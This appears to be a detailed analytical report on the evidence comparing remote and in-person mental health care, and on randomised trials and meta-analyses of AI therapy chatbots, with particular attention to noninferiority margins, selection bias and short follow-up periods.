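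Meta-analyses of depression trials disagree. Hagi and colleagues found an advantage for video. *Telehealth v. face-to-face provision of care to patients with depression* (Scott, Clark and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine trials of phone or video care with 1,268 patients and found a difference of only 0.04, but the confidence interval extended 0.01 beyond an equivalence margin of 0.20. A 2024 review, *Delivery of Allied Health Interventions Using Telehealth Modalities*, pooled nine trials of CBT for depression and found a result that leaned towards in-person therapy.

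| Analysis | Trials or comparisons | People | Gap (95% interval); negative favours in-person | Noninferior within 0.20? | Equivalent within 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer-Keirath and colleagues: video therapy, all diagnoses | 12 | 900 | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.33) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Hagi and colleagues: all diagnoses | 26 | 2,290 | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | Yes | Yes |
| Hagi and colleagues: depression | 6 | 561 | 0.33 (0.01 to 0.64) | Yes | Not shown; video better |
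| *Delivery of Allied Health Interventions Using Telehealth Modalities*: CBT for depression | 9 | 848 | −0.13 (−0.27 to 0.01) | Not shown | Not shown |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in three of these four results. But of those three, one is good evidence that average outcomes were similar, one is too imprecise to be useful, and one is weak evidence that video therapy was slightly less effective.

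### Results after treatment ends

All of this evidence comes from the end of treatment or from a few months of continuing care. Hagi and colleagues report that their trials lasted 23.7 weeks on average and decline to draw conclusions about long-term use. Therapy often lasts longer than the trials did. Meyer-Keirath and colleagues note that a course of therapy lasts about 12 sessions in the United States and 41 in Germany, and they found no randomised comparison of video and in-person care in long-term therapy.

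*Implementation of Telemental Health Services Before COVID-19* (Barnett, Goulding and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 earlier reviews covering 239 studies. It concluded that video could be as effective as in-person care "at least in the short term". Fewer of the reviews covered outcomes after treatment ended, and their findings conflicted. In one review, all eight studies with follow-up data found that patients treated by video had kept their gains. Other reviews included studies in which gains from video faded sooner than gains from in-person therapy. Barnett and colleagues rated eight of the 19 reviews as critically low in quality and none as high.

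The clearest sign of a late difference is in PTSD. One of the reviews compared remote with in-person therapy and found a gap of −0.05 at the end of treatment (interval −0.31 to 0.20, seven comparisons), where negative values favor in-person therapy. Three to six months later, the gap was −0.25 (interval −0.44 to −0.07, five comparisons). The first result doesn't show that the two were equal, because its interval extends below −0.20. A steady gap of −0.2 would fit the data about as well as equality followed by a later difference. In-person therapy may have been slightly better all along, with the end-of-treatment comparisons too imprecise to show it.

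The lack of a significant difference in the therapeutic relationship also does not show that video was equal to in-person therapy. One review in the set had fixed a noninferiority margin of 0.50 for ratings of the working alliance. It found a difference of −0.30, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.07, which fails the noninferiority test because the interval extends below −0.50. In one of their tables, Barnett and colleagues take this to mean that video was inferior, but the result does not establish that either, because the interval includes zero. Therapists' ratings probably caused the shortfall, since patients did not rate the alliance lower on video.

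The best counterexample to a late loss is a Quebec trial, *A Multisite Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trial of the Efficacy of Cognitive-Behavior Therapy* (Bouchard, Dugas and colleagues, 2022). It gave 148 adults with generalised anxiety disorder 15 weekly sessions of CBT, either by video or in person. The main outcome was the severity of the disorder, rated by an interviewer who did not know which format the patient had received, and the researchers set a noninferiority margin of 10% before the trial. Video was noninferior at the end of treatment and 6 and 12 months later. The patients were starting a new course of therapy, so the trial fills part of the gap that the Japanese trial leaves.

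It has limits of its own. Patients in the video group sat in an office at a university clinic, with good privacy and equipment, and not in a parked car or a shared flat. For people who missed the last interview, the researchers carried forward the latest score they had. That method assumes that a missing patient has neither relapsed nor improved since, which tends to make results at 12 months resemble earlier ones. Even so, it is the strongest evidence that a result from the end of treatment can last a year, and it covers one therapy for one disorder. (Both this trial and the Japanese one are among the twelve that Meyer-Keirath and colleagues pooled, so they do not add to that review as independent evidence.)

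### How equal results can come apart

Two treatments can have the same results at week 12 but different results at month 12 for several reasons. Patients may relapse at different rates, for instance because one treatment taught them skills they kept using. They may also drop out of continuing care at different rates and lose the support that kept them well. And the people who return for a late assessment may not be typical of those who started, which can hide a real difference or create a false one.

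Suppose that 100 people receive each treatment and 60 in each group are well at week 12. By month 12, 20% of those 60 have relapsed after in-person therapy and 35% after remote therapy, leaving 48 and 39 people well. If everyone who stayed well attends the final assessment but only a third of those who relapsed do, 92% of the in-person group and 85% of the remote group will still be well among the people assessed. The true figures are 80% and 65%, so the missing patients reduce the apparent gap from 15 percentage points to about 7.

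Real trials are messier, and the distortion can go in either direction. Hagi and colleagues found that, for depression, video did better than in-person care in the longest trials, by 0.39 in a 36-week trial and 0.72 in a 52-week trial. Sceptics of video would expect the opposite. However, each figure comes from a single trial, and the 52-week trial shows how much such a figure can leave out.

That trial is almost certainly Hungerbuehler and colleagues' study in São Paulo, because the number of patients and the size of the effect both match. On the Hamilton depression scale, where lower scores are better, the video group fell from 7.92 to 3.42 over 12 months and the in-person group from 6.19 to 4.45. The video group improved by 2.76 points more, and dividing this by the standard deviation of the final scores gives 0.72. But the video group started 1.73 points worse, so it had more room to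 improve. At month 12, the groups differed by only 1.03 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations, which was not significant. As the researchers say, a difference of about a point between groups who are barely depressed has little clinical importance.

Selective follow-up in the same trial made in-person care look better. The researchers removed patients who relapsed, four from the in-person group and one from the video group, so the final averages left out some of those who had done worst. If each of the five had stayed at 18, the lowest score that counted as a relapse, the gap at month 12 would have been about 1.9 points in favour of video instead of 1.0. By month 6 the in-person group had also lost ten of its 54 patients, compared with three of 53 in the video group, and the long journey to the hospital may be part of the reason. Because the trial had one problem that favoured video and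 another that favoured in-person care, its final averages cannot show which was better.

The 36-week result probably comes from an American trial in housebound people over 50, which a 2021 paper, *Review of the current empirical literature on using videoconferencing*, describes. It compared problem-solving therapy by video, the same therapy in person and supportive phone calls. Video and in-person therapy did not differ at 12 or 24 weeks, and video was better at 36. The advantage appeared late, and an analysis that stopped at week 12 would have missed it. (Barnett and colleagues mention a trial with the same pattern at 36 months. This looks like the same trial with weeks turned into months, in which case their review contains no evidence of a benefit after three years.)

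These cases show that a result at week 12 is weak evidence about month 12 in either direction, but not whether video usually gets better or worse with time. Records of patients treated since the pandemic cover longer periods, but those patients were not randomly assigned to video or in-person therapy.

### How small losses add up

Even when each finding of noninferiority is sound, treatments can get worse over a series of trials if each new treatment is compared with the previous one. Suppose one trial shows that treatment B is at most 0.2 worse than treatment A, and a later trial shows that treatment C is at most 0.2 worse than B. C could then be 0.4 worse than A, despite being noninferior to B. If A is 0.6 better than no treatment, B might be only 0.4 better, C 0.2 better, and the next treatment no better at all. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep.

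The full loss of 0.4 requires bad luck at both steps, but a smaller loss can still exceed the margin. For example, two good trials with about 390 people per arm might each find a gap of −0.05, with an interval that extends 0.14 on either side. Each interval would end at −0.19, so each trial would just pass with a margin of 0.20. Adding the two gaps puts C at −0.10 compared with A. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined interval extends about 0.20 on either side, down to −0.30. The combined evidence therefore does not rule out a loss greater than 0.20, even though both trials passed.

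For AI, in-person therapy could be A, video B and a chatbot C. A health service could learn little about how a chatbot compares with in-person therapy from a trial that found it noninferior to video, especially since video has been well tested against in-person care only for some patients and mostly for less than a year. Trials of AI tools also use various comparators, some much weaker than therapy. Researchers can avoid the drift by comparing each new treatment directly with in-person therapy, or by including an untreated group to see how much benefit is left. Direct comparison with in-person therapy needs the most patients, because therapy is the hardest comparator to match and the noninferiority margin has to be small.

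## What patient records show after the emergency

In their 2021 review, Appleton and colleagues called for "big data studies" that would use the records of whole health services to compare remote with in-person care. Researchers have since published several. For most diagnoses, patients who had more of their care remotely did not do consistently worse, but many of these results are too imprecise to rule out harm. People with schizophrenia may be an exception.

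### The South London study

The fullest of these studies, by Hidalgo-Padilla and colleagues, used the electronic records of a public provider serving about 1.3 million people. It covered five annual cohorts from March 2019 to March 2024, each made up of adults with a psychiatric diagnosis and at least one outpatient or community appointment in the first three months of the year. The researchers counted patients once for each year they qualified, which gave 106,153 observations.

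The researchers calculated the share of each patient's appointments in those three months that took place by video, phone or text. They then searched records from the next nine months for psychiatric hospital admissions, psychiatric assessments in emergency care, and contacts with home treatment teams, which support people through a crisis. Two further outcomes came from software that scanned clinicians' notes for signs that a patient was getting better or worse. The study covers five calendar years, but follow-up periods averaged only 269 days.

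The researchers adjusted the results in four steps. The first covered age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation, and the second covered marital status, recorded loneliness and physical health. The third added diagnosis. The last added severity, measured by recent admissions, emergency assessments, home treatment and psychiatric medication. Almost nobody had remote appointments in 2019, so the findings about remote care come from the four later cohorts.

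After all four steps, more remote care was consistently linked with worse outcomes in schizophrenia and related disorders, but not in dementia, bipolar disorder, depression, anxiety or personality disorders. In the 2023 schizophrenia cohort, each extra 10 percentage points of remote care was associated with 1.06 times the odds of admission (interval 1.03 to 1.09) and 1.04 times the odds of an emergency assessment (1.01 to 1.07). The figures for admission in the three earlier cohorts were 1.06, 1.06 and 1.04, so the pattern outlasted the lockdowns. Many patients probably appear in more than one cohort, so the four results are not independent.

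Patients' shares of remote appointments often differ by much more than ten percentage points, so their odds can differ by much more than 6%. If the relation is log-linear, each further ten points multiplies the odds by 1.06, and going from no remote appointments to half remote multiplies them by 1.06⁵, or about 1.34. The real relation could have another shape. For example, most of the danger might fall on patients whom nobody sees in person for months.

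Odds also differ from risks, because they are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10 in 100 patients would enter hospital if all their care were in person. Their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.34 gives odds of 0.149, which is a risk of about 13%. That is about three more admissions per 100 patients, or a 30% higher risk rather than 34%. If 30 in 100 would enter hospital with in-person care, the same odds ratio raises that to between 36 and 37, an increase of about 22%.

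### Whether remote care was "non-inferior"

Hidalgo-Padilla and colleagues conclude that remote care is "non-inferior" to in-person care for most patients. But they set no non-inferiority margin and describe the study as exploratory. They base their conclusion on odds ratios near 1.00 and a lack of statistically significant harm, which is weaker evidence than showing that any harm falls within a set margin.

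The table below shows what each of their fully adjusted results for hospital admission in the 2023 cohort would mean for a move from no remote care to half remote care, again assuming a log-linear relation. Figures above 1 mean more admissions with more remote care.

| Diagnosis | Odds ratio per extra 10 points (95% interval) | Odds ratio from none to half remote (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 1.06 (1.03–1.09) | 1.34 (1.16–1.54) |
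| Substance use disorders | 1.09 (1.00–1.19) | 1.54 (1.00–2.39) |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.04 (0.97–1.11) | 1.22 (0.86–1.69) |
| Dementia | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) | 1.10 (0.53–2.39) |
| Depression | 0.97 (0.88–1.06) | 0.86 (0.53–1.34) |
| Personality disorders | 0.95 (0.88–1.03) | 0.77 (0.53–1.16) |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.88 (0.77–1.01) | 0.53 (0.27–1.05) |

The interval for depression reaches 1.34, the central estimate for schizophrenia, so the data do not rule out a harm in depression as large as the one that led the researchers to advise caution in schizophrenia. For bipolar disorder, the central estimate itself points towards harm. Remote care looks safest for anxiety and personality disorders, the only two diagnoses that would pass if the margin were an odds ratio of, say, 1.20. The researchers separately analysed only diagnoses with at least 1,000 patients in at least one year. This left out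 eating disorders, although people with them used remote care more than most.

For all patients together, the 2023 odds ratio for admission was 1.02 per ten points (1.01 to 1.04). This was significant by the usual standard but not by the stricter one the researchers used because they tested five outcomes. Such corrections reduce false alarms but also make real harm easier to miss, so missing the stricter standard is little reassurance about safety.

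### Why remote patients looked healthier

In the 2023 cohort, each ten-point increase in remote care was associated with 0.97 times the odds of an emergency assessment before the researchers adjusted for severity, and 1.02 times the odds afterward. Remote care probably seemed protective before the adjustment because clinicians saw their most unwell patients in person, and those patients were more likely to go to an emergency department whatever form their appointments took.

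Adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. These records didn't include standard symptom scores or clinicians' reasons for choosing one format over another. If clinicians saw some patients in person because of concerns they didn't record, remote care looks safer than it is, even after adjustment.

The figures on deaths suggest that this happened. In the 2023 cohort, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of care delivered remotely was associated with 6% lower odds of death, which Hidalgo-Padilla and colleagues count as support for the safety of remote care. Over the full range, that would give all-remote patients about 46% lower odds of death than patients seen only in person. Phone calls are unlikely to have such an effect, and it is more likely that frail and physically ill people had more of their appointments in person. *Specialty-specific Evaluation of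 Virtual care Outcomes* (2025), a study of 9.3 million matched visits in Ontario, also reports more hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths among patients seen in person, across nearly all of medicine.

Some errors could also make remote care look worse than it is. Clinicians may phone patients who have stopped coming to the clinic, and someone with schizophrenia who stops coming may already be relapsing. An admission can also be a good outcome if it means somebody noticed the relapse in time. But the researchers measured severity partly during the three months of remote care. If remote care led to a crisis in those months, adjusting for severity would count the crisis as existing illness and hide some of the harm.

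### Other records

American studies of people with severe mental illness disagree. *Use of Telemedicine and Quality of Care Among Medicare Enrollees* (2023) covers 120,050 people with schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder, the form of bipolar disorder with full manic episodes. It compares patients whose practices moved almost entirely to remote care with patients whose practices stayed largely in person. The remote group had 13% more mental health visits, with no difference in hospital and emergency use, in how reliably they took their medication, or in deaths. Comparing practices reduces selection bias, because a practice that moves online does so for nearly all its patients, not only the healthier ones. This makes the study the best evidence to set against the South London result. But it combines two diagnoses, so the average could hide an effect confined to schizophrenia.

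*Association Between Telemedicine Use in Nonmetropolitan Counties and Quality of Care* (Wang, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) compared counties outside big cities, using data on 118,670 people with similar diagnoses. In counties with more remote care, patients saw specialists somewhat more often and were more likely to have a follow-up appointment after leaving hospital. They also had more psychiatric admissions. Clinicians may have detected more relapses because they had more contact with patients, or remote contact may have prevented fewer relapses. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Across the three studies, the risk of remote care in schizophrenia is plausible but unproven. It still seems sensible to keep seeing these patients in person regularly, since an unnecessary visit does much less harm than a missed relapse.

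*Primary care consultation modality and acute mental health service use in adults* (Hidalgo-Padilla, Gogarty and colleagues, 2026) used family doctors' records for 107,993 people with depression, anxiety or severe mental illness in one London borough. Of the remote consultations, 96% were by phone. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of consultations held remotely was associated with 4% more emergency contacts with mental health teams. It was also associated with an estimated 3% more admissions, with an interval from 0% to 7%. The researchers interpret the admissions result as a sign that remote consulting did not cause serious deterioration, but the interval includes an increase as large as the one in emergency contacts. They also note that doctors may phone patients they are already worried about.

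For depression, the Turkish cohort that Akalın and Şentürk Cankorur followed has far fewer patients than the London records but much better measurements. Most patients began with moderate to severe symptoms, averaging about 25 points on the Hamilton depression scale. After adjustment for starting scores, online patients finished 0.79 points better than in-person patients, with an interval from 2.22 points better to 0.65 points worse. Online care is therefore unlikely to be much worse, at least for people like these, who had chosen it and owned the equipment. The study excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, and one psychiatrist did all the ratings, knowing whether each patient was treated online or in person. By the last assessment, 17 of the 60 in-person patients and 11 of the 60 online patients had no score.

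### Who had less remote care

In South London, patients were less likely to have much remote care if they were Black, had no partner, had loneliness recorded in their notes, had recent crises or took several kinds of psychiatric medication. People with impaired mobility also had less remote care, although they stood to gain most from avoiding the journey. Patients in poorer neighbourhoods unexpectedly had more remote care than those in richer ones. The records do not show which patients lacked a phone or a private room, which preferred the clinic, or which had a clinician who insisted on seeing them in person.

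These comparisons leave out people whom remote care did not reach at all, because a patient needed at least one appointment to enter a cohort. The 2020 cohort had 14,779 people, a third fewer than the previous year's 22,082. Some of the missing patients may have recovered or stayed away by choice. Others were presumably among the people British staff said in 2020 they had lost contact with.

The racial gap also appears in New York, though it is small. *Race and Ethnicity and Diffusion of Telemedicine in Medicaid for Schizophrenia Care* (Normand, Leckman-Westin and colleagues, 2025) covers 30,990 people with schizophrenia on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. At any given time in the first year of the pandemic, Black patients who had not yet had a remote visit were about 10% less likely to have their first one than comparable White patients, and Latino patients were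 about 5% less likely. Within an average of 18 days, 95% of the agencies treating these patients were providing at least a tenth of their schizophrenia visits remotely.

Remote care has barely reached places with no specialists, although many American policymakers hoped it would. About 60% of US counties have no practising psychiatrist. Jorem, Wilcock and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, followed 17,742 specialists who treated Medicare patients from 2018 to 2023. They compared those who worked almost wholly remotely in 2021 with those who held at most 40% of their visits remotely. The share of visits with rural patients grew by only 0.88 percentage points more in the remote group. The share with patients in counties without a psychiatrist grew by 0.12 points more, which could be chance. Some of the increase in distant patients came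 from existing patients who had moved away. The remote group also treated fewer people with low incomes and severe mental illness, although these specialists were already working mostly in cities before the pandemic.

Poor internet connections are part of the explanation. According to *Quantifying the Digital Divide* (2023), 18.5% of rural veterans in US mental health care lived where broadband was inadequate, compared with 1.8% of urban veterans. *Patterns of Internet Use in People Diagnosed With Severe Mental Illness* (2025) cites British research in which the share of people with psychosis who were digitally excluded fell from 30% in 2011 to 18% in 2016. Even if that decline continued into the pandemic, a service that moved wholly online would have lost some of the patients who most needed monitoring.

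### What became of the doubts of 2021

Digital exclusion is the doubt with the clearest support, while the evidence on new patients is more mixed. *Improved Access to Behavioral Health Care for Patients* (2025) reports that the odds of patients completing a scheduled visit at a large New York clinic nearly doubled between spring 2019 and spring 2020. For people with schizophrenia, however, the odds of completing a first visit fell to 0.37 times those of the year before, though the first lockdown may have kept people away for other reasons. In South London, the link between remote care and admission was clearest among patients who had been with the service longest. Clinicians had feared the opposite, but the long-standing patients may simply include more people with schizophrenia.

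An early gain in access for new patients faded in Ontario. In *Virtual Care Expansion and Physician Follow-Up Among Youth*, Wennberg, Hamovitch and colleagues (2026) studied people aged 10 to 24 whose first contact with mental health care was a hospital visit for self-harm, a mood disorder or psychosis. Before 2020, about 18 in 100 of those sent home from an emergency department saw a doctor about their mental health within a week. After the province expanded its payments for remote visits in March 2020, the figure rose by almost 5 per 100. It then fell by 0.31 per 100 each month relative to the earlier trend. At that pace the gain would disappear in about 16 months, so a study that ended in autumn 2020 would still have found an improvement. Remote care may not have caused the decline, since fewer of these young people had a regular doctor by the end of the study, and from December 2022 Ontario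 paid less for remote visits with patients new to the doctor.

If clinicians miss visible signs of illness over the phone, phone care should have worse outcomes than video care. The South London data cannot test this because they do not separate the two. *Impact of Remote Appointments on the Outcomes of Community Mental Health Nurses* (Kenwright, Fairclough and Graham, 2025) does separate them, using the records of ten English nurses. Of patients who had only phone appointments, 47% dropped out, compared with 17% on video and 20% in person. Phone patients were also less likely to improve. The gap is probably exaggerated, because 88 of the 148 phone-only patients were treated under pandemic restrictions, when many people dropped out of treatment, and because anyone who left after one call counted as phone-only. Patients who mixed in-person and remote appointments did at least as well as those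 who came in every time, which fits the preference for a mixture that early reviewers reported.

A related worry is that remote visits may weaken physical health care. *Primary Care by Telehealth and Care Quality in the Veterans Health Administration* (2026) reports that the quality of veterans' general medical care fell on most measures once half or more of their visits were remote, with the largest fall in flu vaccination. When fewer than half were remote, screening for depression was as good as for veterans who had no remote visits.

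Akalın and Şentürk Cankorur cite a Polish survey of 354 patients in which the share preferring video rose from 47% in 2020 to 96% in 2023. Most respondents saw video as a way to continue treatment, not as a substitute for an in-person first assessment. McBain and colleagues found that monthly outpatient mental health spending in Medicare rose from $71,109 per 10,000 people before the pandemic to $87,792 afterwards, in 2023 dollars. The figures show no sign of savings, but they do not establish that remote care caused the increase.

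The remaining doubts about remote care are essentially untested. Routine records do not show whether patients could speak freely at home, whether their bonds with clinicians weakened over the years, or whether therapists still delivered treatments as designed. The London researchers also analysed each year separately, so they did not compare several years of mostly remote care with several years of mostly in-person care.

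Even this partial answer took six years. South London's mental health services shifted to remote care in spring 2020, the researchers received approval to use the records in June 2022, and their results appeared in June 2026. Part of the delay was avoidable. According to *Remote consultations in mental health*, only four of 32 London projects planned in 2020 set out to study clinical outcomes or cost, and only nine intended to record who their participants were. The provider's record system at first had no way to log a video call, so staff entered most early ones as phone calls. Those who want to adopt AI tools now and learn from their use are relying on the same kind of evidence, which will come late and cover only the questions for which someone collected data from the start.

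## What trials of AI mental health tools show, and for how long

Researchers have tested AI mental health tools mainly in trials of about two months or less. People who used a chatbot usually ended the trial with somewhat fewer symptoms of depression than people who got nothing. Results were mixed when the comparison group had a workbook or another chatbot. Few trials have compared an AI tool with a therapist, and very few have measured outcomes at six months.

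### Therabot against a waiting list

According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Psychiatrist Michael Heinz and psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it at Dartmouth College in 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 210 American adults through online advertisements. All had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

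*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025), a review of 14 chatbot studies, reports large differences of about 0.85 standard deviations for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating concerns. Users spent an average of six hours with the tool, and their gains persisted at the last measurement, at eight weeks. The safeguards included a protocol for detecting crises.

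Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Mirror*, note that everyone in the trial knew who had Therabot and that nobody in the comparison group received therapy from a human. Participants rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference may have arisen because they were pleased to get the new treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users trusted the tool about as much as people trust a mental health professional. That comparison must rest on figures from outside the trial, since no group in the trial saw a therapist.

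The design also cannot show which part of Therabot helped. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the developers' explanations: content from established therapies, access at any hour, and free conversation instead of scripted replies, which is the only one of the three that needs a language model.

### A workbook and ChatGPT as comparators

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared Limbic Care, a generative AI app that teaches CBT through conversation, with a digital workbook that presents the same CBT course in plain text and pictures. They recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores from an online panel that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 322 got the app and 218 got the workbook. No clinician took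 part in either group.

Over six weeks, app users opened their material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. The researchers had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more. The trial did not show this, nor did it test whether the app and workbook were equivalent. But it was large enough that, with no dropouts, a simple comparison of the groups would have detected a true difference of 0.25 standard deviations about 80% of the time. Any extra relief from conversation over six weeks is therefore probably small.

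App users who chose the more therapy-like "guided sessions" improved more on anxiety, but the sessions may not be the cause, since people who are already recovering may find them easier to start. The research team had developed the app, and its in-house therapists wrote the workbook. The team therefore had an interest in the app doing well, which makes the favourable engagement figures a little less convincing and the disappointing symptom scores more convincing.

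*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a purpose-built generative app, with ChatGPT, the kind of tool most people use. ChatMind is based on solution-focused therapy, which directs people towards small practical steps. The team enrolled 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed data from 147. Of those, 44 were to have nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks, 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

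On the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, ChatMind users did better than the questionnaire-only group by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT users by 0.44. On a second depression scale the differences were smaller and not significant, and neither tool had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The two chatbots differed by only 0.03 standard deviations on the PHQ-9, but the groups were too small to show that ordinary ChatGPT works as well as a product designed for therapy. The confidence interval around that difference would extend roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way.

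ChatMind also had a lower completion rate than ChatGPT (39% of users finished all their sessions, compared with 62%), and substantially more of its users dropped out of the study. The two completion rates are not quite comparable, because the team tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to report their own.

### AI feedback and human feedback

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) describes a trial that did include human therapists. The 263 participants had social anxiety disorder, and most took a nine-week online CBT course. They did exercises each week, and some received written comments on their work. The researchers misinformed some participants about the source of the comments to separate the effect of the comments from the effect of believing that a person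 had written them.

- 44 people got AI comments and knew it, and 45 got human comments and knew it.
- 44 people got AI comments that the researchers presented as human, and 43 got human comments that they presented as AI.
- 44 people took the course with no comments.
- 43 people waited.

A language model drafted each comment, and a licensed psychologist read it before it was sent. The psychologist never changed a comment, which is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because there were at most about 800 comments, and finding no faults in 800 is compatible with a true fault rate of about one in 270. Ten of the 13 human therapists were psychology students in their last term of clinical training.

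At the end of the course, people who received AI comments scored 1.15 points worse on a 68-point social anxiety scale. This is a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.53 worse to 0.33 better. Hlynsson and colleagues had set a noninferiority margin of 0.30, so AI feedback failed the noninferiority test. The result is almost identical to Meyer-Keirath and colleagues' pooled result for video therapy, and just as inconclusive. Stockholm University announced in *AI or human?* (2026) that patients had improved "almost equally", which fairly describes the main estimate, but the trial does not rule out a loss larger than the margin.

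The trial was too small for its purpose. The researchers had planned for 480 people but stopped early, and 80 of the 176 people who received comments gave no final score. Among those who did, the AI group was worse by 0.28, close to the margin, although dropout may have distorted that figure. The researchers say they fixed the margin in advance, but they did not register the trial publicly until April 2026, when recruitment was ending.

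A deeper problem is that the comments may have had no effect. People who took the course without them did just as well as people who received them, with a difference of 0.09 in favour of no comments. If human feedback has no effect, AI feedback could match it without having any effect either. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that only 20 of the 44 people without comments gave a final score, so the trial could have missed a real benefit of feedback.

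Before treatment, 74% of the people screened thought human feedback more credible than AI feedback. What participants were told about the source of their feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms. But the deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), people told that a human wrote their comments gave an average answer of 46.5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about patients who are sure they are dealing with a machine, or sure they are not.

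| Trial and tool | People | Comparator | Treatment; last measurement | Dropout and missing data | Result | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues: Therabot | 210 | Waiting list | 4 weeks; week 8 | No figure in Im and Woo | Better by about 0.85 (depression) and 0.84 (anxiety) | Protocol for detecting crises |
| McFadyen and colleagues: Limbic Care | 540 | Digital workbook | 6 weeks; week 6 | 9 workbook users excluded for protocol deviations | Similar symptoms; more use of the app | None in treatment |
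| Kuta and colleagues: ChatMind | 185 enrolled, 147 analysed | ChatGPT; questionnaires only | 3 weeks; week 3 | Higher dropout with ChatMind | Depression (PHQ-9): better by 0.47 than questionnaires only; 0.03 from ChatGPT | None in treatment; automatic referral to helplines |
| Hlynsson and colleagues: AI comments in online CBT | 263 | Human comments; no comments; waiting list | 9 weeks; week 9 | 45% of people with comments gave no final score | Worse by 0.10 than human comments; noninferiority not shown | Psychologist read every AI comment |

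### What the pooled trials show

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten trials with 1,301 people. At the end of treatment, chatbot users had less depression than various control groups (d = −0.40, where negative numbers favour the chatbot), but their anxiety did not differ significantly (d = −0.03). The reviewers suggest this is partly because only one chatbot used exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear.

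Eight of the ten tools were rule-based. The two generative ones were XiaoE, which Chinese students used for a week, and a GPT-based tool that another Chinese team tested for three weeks. The analysis includes neither Therabot nor Limbic Care, although the reviewers updated their search in August 2026. The main figure therefore mostly reflects an older kind of software and is weak evidence for tools built on current language models.

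The overall effect of −0.40 is also less certain than its interval suggests. Yuan and colleagues report effects of −0.25 for the rule-based tools and −0.27 for the generative ones. The average of all ten trials must fall between these unless the two calculations weighted the trials differently. The subgroup calculations appear to give large trials much more weight, and weighting all ten trials that way would give an overall effect of about −0.25. The largest trial, with 487 people in Malawi, found an effect of only −0.07. A statistical test also suggested that small trials with disappointing results might be missing from the literature, although such tests are unreliable with ten trials. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

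The effect size was similar in a meta-analysis of generative tools alone, which covered 20 trials and was published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The effect on depression was −0.21, but its interval included zero under a more cautious calculation. Fourteen trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few trials followed participants for more than three months.

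Two other reviews report higher averages. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials of several types of chatbots, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* looked at university students. The student figures in the table come only from comparisons with inactive or low-intensity control groups.

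| Analysis | Trials or comparisons | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: CBT chatbots, mostly rule-based | 10 (8 for anxiety) | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Yesil: generative tools | 20 in all | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | – |
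| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* | 3 (4 for anxiety) | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |

AI mental health tools seem likely to have a small average benefit for depression, probably an effect size between 0.2 and 0.4. The benefit for anxiety is much less certain. A particular product may not match the average. Yuan and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new trial could range from −1.15, a very large benefit, to 0.34, a modest harm.

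### Trials against therapists and trials beyond six months

Brief searches of PubMed Central, arXiv, news sites and the wider web in early December 2026 found no trial known to have compared an unsupervised generative tool with a human therapist using a margin fixed in advance. The Swedish trial used such a margin, but it also involved a psychologist. Two other trials compared a chatbot with therapy from a person, with conflicting results.

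Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial of 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in conflict zones. Some had daily support from a chatbot called Friend, and the others had three one-hour sessions of psychotherapy a week. Both groups became less anxious, but the women with therapists improved more. Three sessions a week is far more than most health services offer, so the trial doesn't show how the chatbot compares with ordinary weekly therapy.

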